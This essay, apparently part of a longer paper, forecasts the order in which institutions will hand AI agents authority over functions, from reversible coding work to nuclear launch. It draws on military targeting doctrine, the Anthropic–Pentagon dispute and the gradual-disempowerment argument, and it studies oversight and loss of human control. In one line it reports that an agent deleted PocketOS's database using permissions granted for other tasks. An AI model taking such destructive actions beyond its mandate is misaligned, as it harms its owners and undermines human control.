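This year's practice gives the second premise some support. Robinhood limits how much money an agent can trade with, Anthropic's automatic checks block commands that look irreversible, and California leaves decisions to refuse treatment to clinicians. But while a navy chooses the mode of its own guns, an agent's supplier often chooses for its users. When Anthropic made automatic checks the default in Claude Code, agents gained authority from many people who had never changed the setting. Authority could spread faster than users would have chosen, because a supplier profits when people use its agents more and bears little of the loss when one deletes a customer's files.

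The third premise is hardly in doubt, since the same agent can tidy a spreadsheet and send money abroad.

The conclusion predicts the order in which institutions will give AI agents authority to perform functions, but not the dates. It does not predict the order in which AI will become able to perform them. In what follows, a function counts as delegated once most institutions that use AI for it let the AI act without getting approval for each action.

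### The forecast

| Place | Function | Why it comes here | Practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (early) | Digital work that someone can undo, such as editing code with saved versions | Checking each step is expensive, and most errors are cheap to reverse | Agrees |
| 2 (early) | Defence at machine speed, such as blocking an attack on a website | A person would be too late, and a wrong block rarely does visible harm | Agrees |
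| 3 (early) | Decisions in the affected person's favour, such as approving a treatment | That person has no reason to object, and the institution can usually afford the error | Mostly agrees, though many firms still sign for refunds |
| 4 (middle) | Spending within a cap | The owner knows the most they can lose, but may not get it back | Agrees |
| 5 (middle) | Running AI research | It saves much labour and rivals are doing it, but errors may go unnoticed and harm outsiders | Ahead of the forecast |
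| 6 (middle) | Decisions against people with little power to object, such as cutting a benefit | It saves labour and victims can rarely make the institution pay, but past scandals have made governments wary | Mixed |
| 7 (late) | Irreversible acts with visible victims, such as surgery | The public will want someone to answer for a death | Driverless taxis disagree |
| 8 (late) | Force against persons | An error kills the wrong person, and many people object on principle | Agrees, apart from disputed reports |
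| 9 (late) | Nuclear launch | A mistake could kill millions, including those who delegated the decision | Agrees |

The Pentagon's rules offer a small piece of evidence for the top of the table. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reported that new guidance on this kind of development took effect on 8 September. The update to the directive on autonomous weapons was due five days earlier and is still unpublished. However, the existence of this guidance doesn't mean that agents may write military software unattended.

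The handover of AI research has moved faster than its place in the middle of the predicted order suggests. People at Anthropic still set the goals, but software monitors nearly all of what the company's agents do. AI research may belong among the functions handed over early, partly because the company doesn't bear all the harm from an error. A failed experiment sets it back little, since it can run another, and if a flaw in the research carries over into a later model, much of the harm may fall on other people.

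Driverless taxis are the clearest counterexample to the forecast. Waymo's cars run without a driver even though a car can kill a pedestrian in full view. Removing the driver saves labour, and regulators can judge the cars on a record of hundreds of millions of miles. The forecast needs an exception for narrow tasks in which a machine has a long record of making fewer mistakes than people.

Few of the functions handed over late make it possible to build such a record. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a machine errs less than once in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 consecutive cases without an error. A taxi company can collect these from ordinary trips, but an army testing a weapon that selects human targets could collect them only by letting the weapon make those selections.

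### One agent, many functions

A ship's gun has one kind of target, so a captain who switches on its automatic mode knows roughly what it may do. An agent inside a company's systems can correct a spelling mistake, email a customer and delete a database with the same tools. The forecast ranks tasks by how early they will be delegated, but owners often grant permission by tool or account. Permission meant for a task delegated early can then cover one expected to be delegated late, which is how PocketOS lost its database.

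Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work, while an observer can only watch and press an emergency stop. The paper treats the level as a designer's choice, separate from what the agent is able to do. Mitchell and colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that risks to people grow as users give up control.

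A single autonomy level for a whole agent is a poor measure of danger. An agent that sorts holiday photographs with nobody watching can do less harm than one that proposes air strikes for a tired person to approve. Levels are more useful when an owner sets one for each task. An accountant might only observe an agent while it matches receipts, but insist on approving every payment to a new supplier. If the forecast is right, such mixed arrangements should become normal.

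### Reversible steps that add up

A change that is easy to undo at first can be hard to undo a year later, because other people have come to rely on it. Suppose a company hands 20 tasks to agents and has a 95 per cent chance of being able to take back any one of them. If those chances are independent, it has only a 36 per cent chance of being able to take back all 20. If the same few employees know how to do all the tasks, the chance is higher, but the company could lose the ability to take back any of them when those employees leave. Michigan had laid off hundreds of its fraud investigators, so switching off the computer could not by itself restore the old system.

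Kulveit and colleagues extend this worry to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, that need weakens. People then have less economic power, and so less political power to correct the trend, even though no single step looked like a loss of control.

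Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, replied that this outcome is unlikely if developers can make each AI system reliably do what its user intends. People could then ask their own systems where they were losing influence and how to keep it. The reply holds up well for people who have such a system and the means to act on its advice. It is weaker where anyone who slows down loses ground to competitors, because a firm may understand the problem and still be unable to adopt the remedy without falling behind.

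The older cases support each side in part. Supervision of air defences became nominal over decades without any announcement, which fits Bode and Watts's account of an unspoken norm. But the Air Force took back Patriot's authority to fire, and more than 160 countries gave up landmines. In both reversals, people could point to deaths, and someone had the power to change the rule. With a slow loss of influence, there may be no particular event to react to and no one able to reverse it.

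### From defence to attack and from tool to coordinator

Permission can also spread from one task to a similar one. People who let a program block an attacker's traffic may next let it break into the attacker's computer to stop the attack there. The same argument from speed applies to both, but a mistake in the second task damages someone else's computer, perhaps a stranger's that the attacker had taken over.

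Coordination is harder to limit, since an agent that assigns work to other agents may never do anything irreversible itself. CSIS argues that this is becoming true in war, where the software that directs drones will make the decision to kill and the drones will carry it out. Software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and chooses when to strike would meet the directive's "select and engage" test. CSIS therefore wants the directive to cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill.

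Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, shows how a tool can grow into a coordinator. In 2016 it was a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers. It now also keeps drones out of each other's way, distinguishes friend from foe, and takes in data from satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians' reports. The nearest American equivalent is Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Pentagon decided in March 2026 to give it stable long-term funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

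CSIS expects such software to choose targets without an operator "soon", so the argument is mainly about the near future. The proposed definition is also very wide. It would cover software that schedules fuel for bombers, because that contributes to a kill, and if all such software needed senior review, the reviewers might start signing without reading. A narrower definition would cover only software whose choice normally determines what gets hit.

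The software's uses are already multiplying. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* proposes similar tools for resupplying artillery with ammunition and for planning daily air missions, which takes 72 hours. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* urges the Pentagon to rethink the balance between human judgment and machine speed at every level of command, though Scale sells AI to the military. Just Security finds it unclear how the current directive would apply to agents that plan and carry out many steps.

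Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, with AI tools helping to manage the data. Even at that pace, an average of one target every 86 seconds, humans could have approved each one. If an officer needed ten minutes per target, seven officers on duty at a time could have checked them all, and planners had probably chosen many targets beforehand.

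An officer with ten minutes may still fail to notice that the underlying record is wrong. American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school early in the war because reportedly outdated data labelled it a military facility, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. AI's role is unclear. The officer faces the same difficulty as a Patriot operator whose only evidence was the computer's own label.

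Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) argues that human judgment remained central to targeting in Iran. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that technology may come to drive human decisions rather than support them. Both can be right if officers make the final choice from a list that software has narrowed and ranked.

### The revised targeting doctrine

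In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had approved a new version of its targeting doctrine in April without publishing it. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) reports that a person starts every action under the existing procedures, while the new text foresees systems in which AI starts some steps and a person monitors them. This would move those steps from semi-autonomous to operator-supervised.

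In *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a post on a software company's blog, Wondrasek (2026) takes this to mean that a human will no longer always pull the trigger. The wording quoted in the post, "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", doesn't establish this, because an action could be pointing a camera or adding a building to a list. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets by themselves. Outsiders can't tell which steps the text covers while it remains secret.

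The reported change fits the forecast, since machines gain authority to search and sort well before they gain authority to kill. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, recommends much the same order. It would give machines more latitude to gather intelligence and classify sensor data, but require immediate human approval for designating and attacking a target.

The early steps can still affect the later ones. Another INSS paper warns of systems that reinforce their own assumptions by relying on data they have already processed. For example, a program might flag a building, send a drone to look, analyze the footage itself and raise its estimate. The officer would see two pieces of evidence that agree, although both depend on the same program's analysis.

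Some safeguards against this are simple. Wondrasek describes a proposal to hide the machine's confidence score until an analyst has recorded an independent judgment, and to separate the person who finds targets from the one who authorises attacks. Both take time, but the doctrine is reportedly meant to speed up operations.

Official assurances of human control are firmer than the rules. Good Morning America (2026) reports that President Trump told Time magazine in April that he "wouldn't allow AI" to make lethal decisions. A defence official told NOTUS that an operator has always been in the loop under the directive on autonomous weapons. But the directive allows senior officials to approve exceptions. The official may be describing current practice correctly, but commanders could change it without breaking the rule.

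A Senate committee's draft defence bill would tighten the rules somewhat. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require a way to stop each system, records of how the system selected targets, and a central record of failures and near misses. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and it relies on a testing office whose proposed budget has fallen by two-thirds.

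### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is mostly about who may limit the military's use of AI. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, the Arms Control Association reports. Anthropic kept two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In March the Pentagon designated the company a national security risk to its supply chain under two laws, which shut it out of military contracts.

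The courts have split on the two designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic petitioned against that ruling on 13 October. In late November, Morse expected the full court to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

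Anthropic and the Pentagon both put the use of force against people late in the order of delegation, but they disagree about whether a supplier can refuse to let it be delegated sooner. Anthropic doubted the models' reliability and objected that proper guardrails don't exist. It also offered to help with research to make the models more reliable, and allowed that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. The Pentagon says that people make the decisions on force.

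A supplier probably knows more than its customers about how its model fails. But a government answers to voters, and a supplier that can set one limit could later set others that voters haven't approved. The appeals court also worried that heavily restricted models might shut down during an operation. That concern applies more to a model that stops without warning than to a limit written into a contract, which commanders can plan around.

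Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, so other suppliers have reason to hesitate before refusing. Gary Corn, a former lawyer for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that the dispute is mainly about how fast the military chooses to "run with scissors". If refusing becomes expensive, machines could gain authority to use force sooner than the older cases suggest.

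### Good reasons and mere explanations

A driver of delegation can explain why people hand over a function without justifying the decision. Speed is a good reason to delegate when an outside threat sets the deadline and the machine is accurate enough, but a poor one when the system's owner creates the time pressure, as with launch on warning. The belief that a function is non-lethal justifies delegating it only if that belief is correct. Reversibility justifies delegation only if someone will actually undo the harm in time to help the victim.

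Keeping one's own people out of danger is another good reason to delegate to machines, and a strong one in war. CSIS reports that after Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the rescue of its two crew members took 155 aircraft. But Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that taking humans out of decisions to kill makes killing easier, and therefore makes going to war easier. A government that expects to lose few of its own people may accept risks to others that it would otherwise refuse.

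An accountability gap is never a good reason to delegate. It doesn't make the machine faster, more accurate or less harmful, and only shifts the consequences of errors to other people. Applying the delegation rule therefore means asking whether the institution would still delegate if it answered fully for every mistake. The maker of the automated eye test agreed to such terms and still sold its product. Michigan very probably would not have used its fraud system on those terms.

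The judges in the Iran Air case thought fear of liability could make troops too cautious. That is a fair reason to protect individual soldiers from lawsuits, but a weaker reason to leave victims uncompensated, because a government can shield the soldier and still compensate the family. An expert in Small Wars Journal (2026) says ambiguity "serves the interest of those deploying these systems". In the same article, the military ethicist Jovana Davidovic argues that developers bear responsibility for what their AI systems do.

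None of these reasons is enough for people who reject machine killing on principle. Wondrasek reports that Pope Leo XIV's encyclical of May 2026 forbids entrusting lethal or other irreversible decisions to artificial systems. Taken literally, that would probably rule out driverless cars as well as autonomous weapons.

### What would refute the forecast

The nine places in the predicted order make 36 pairs of functions. A later researcher could record when institutions delegated each function and count how many pairs came in the predicted order. If the forecast were no better than chance, about 18 pairs would match, and the probability of 27 or more matching would be about 4 per cent. A fair count would leave out pairs whose order was already clear in 2026, because getting those right would not be evidence that the forecast works.

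Several observations would count against particular parts of the forecast:

- Many armies let machines choose people as targets while most offices still approve each reversible step an agent takes. Confirmation that Russia's V2U drone selects soldiers by itself would be one case of this, though a single army under heavy jamming would not settle the matter.
- Governments let AI refuse benefits or treatment before they let it approve them.
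- AI agents cause several visible deaths in one field, and nobody reduces their authority or adds new limits.
- Institutions hand over irreversible acts without any record of the machine's errors, even though a person would have had time to decide.

The European Union's new liability rules offer a test of how much accountability gaps matter, because they cover injury and damage to private property but not purely financial losses. If fear of liability restrains delegation, suppliers in Europe should put tighter limits on agents that could injure someone or damage a home than on agents that could only lose money, and the difference should grow once the rules apply. Suppliers might already be more careful about injuries, so only a growing difference would be evidence that liability matters. If the difference doesn't change, accountability gaps matter less than Michigan and Robodebt suggest.
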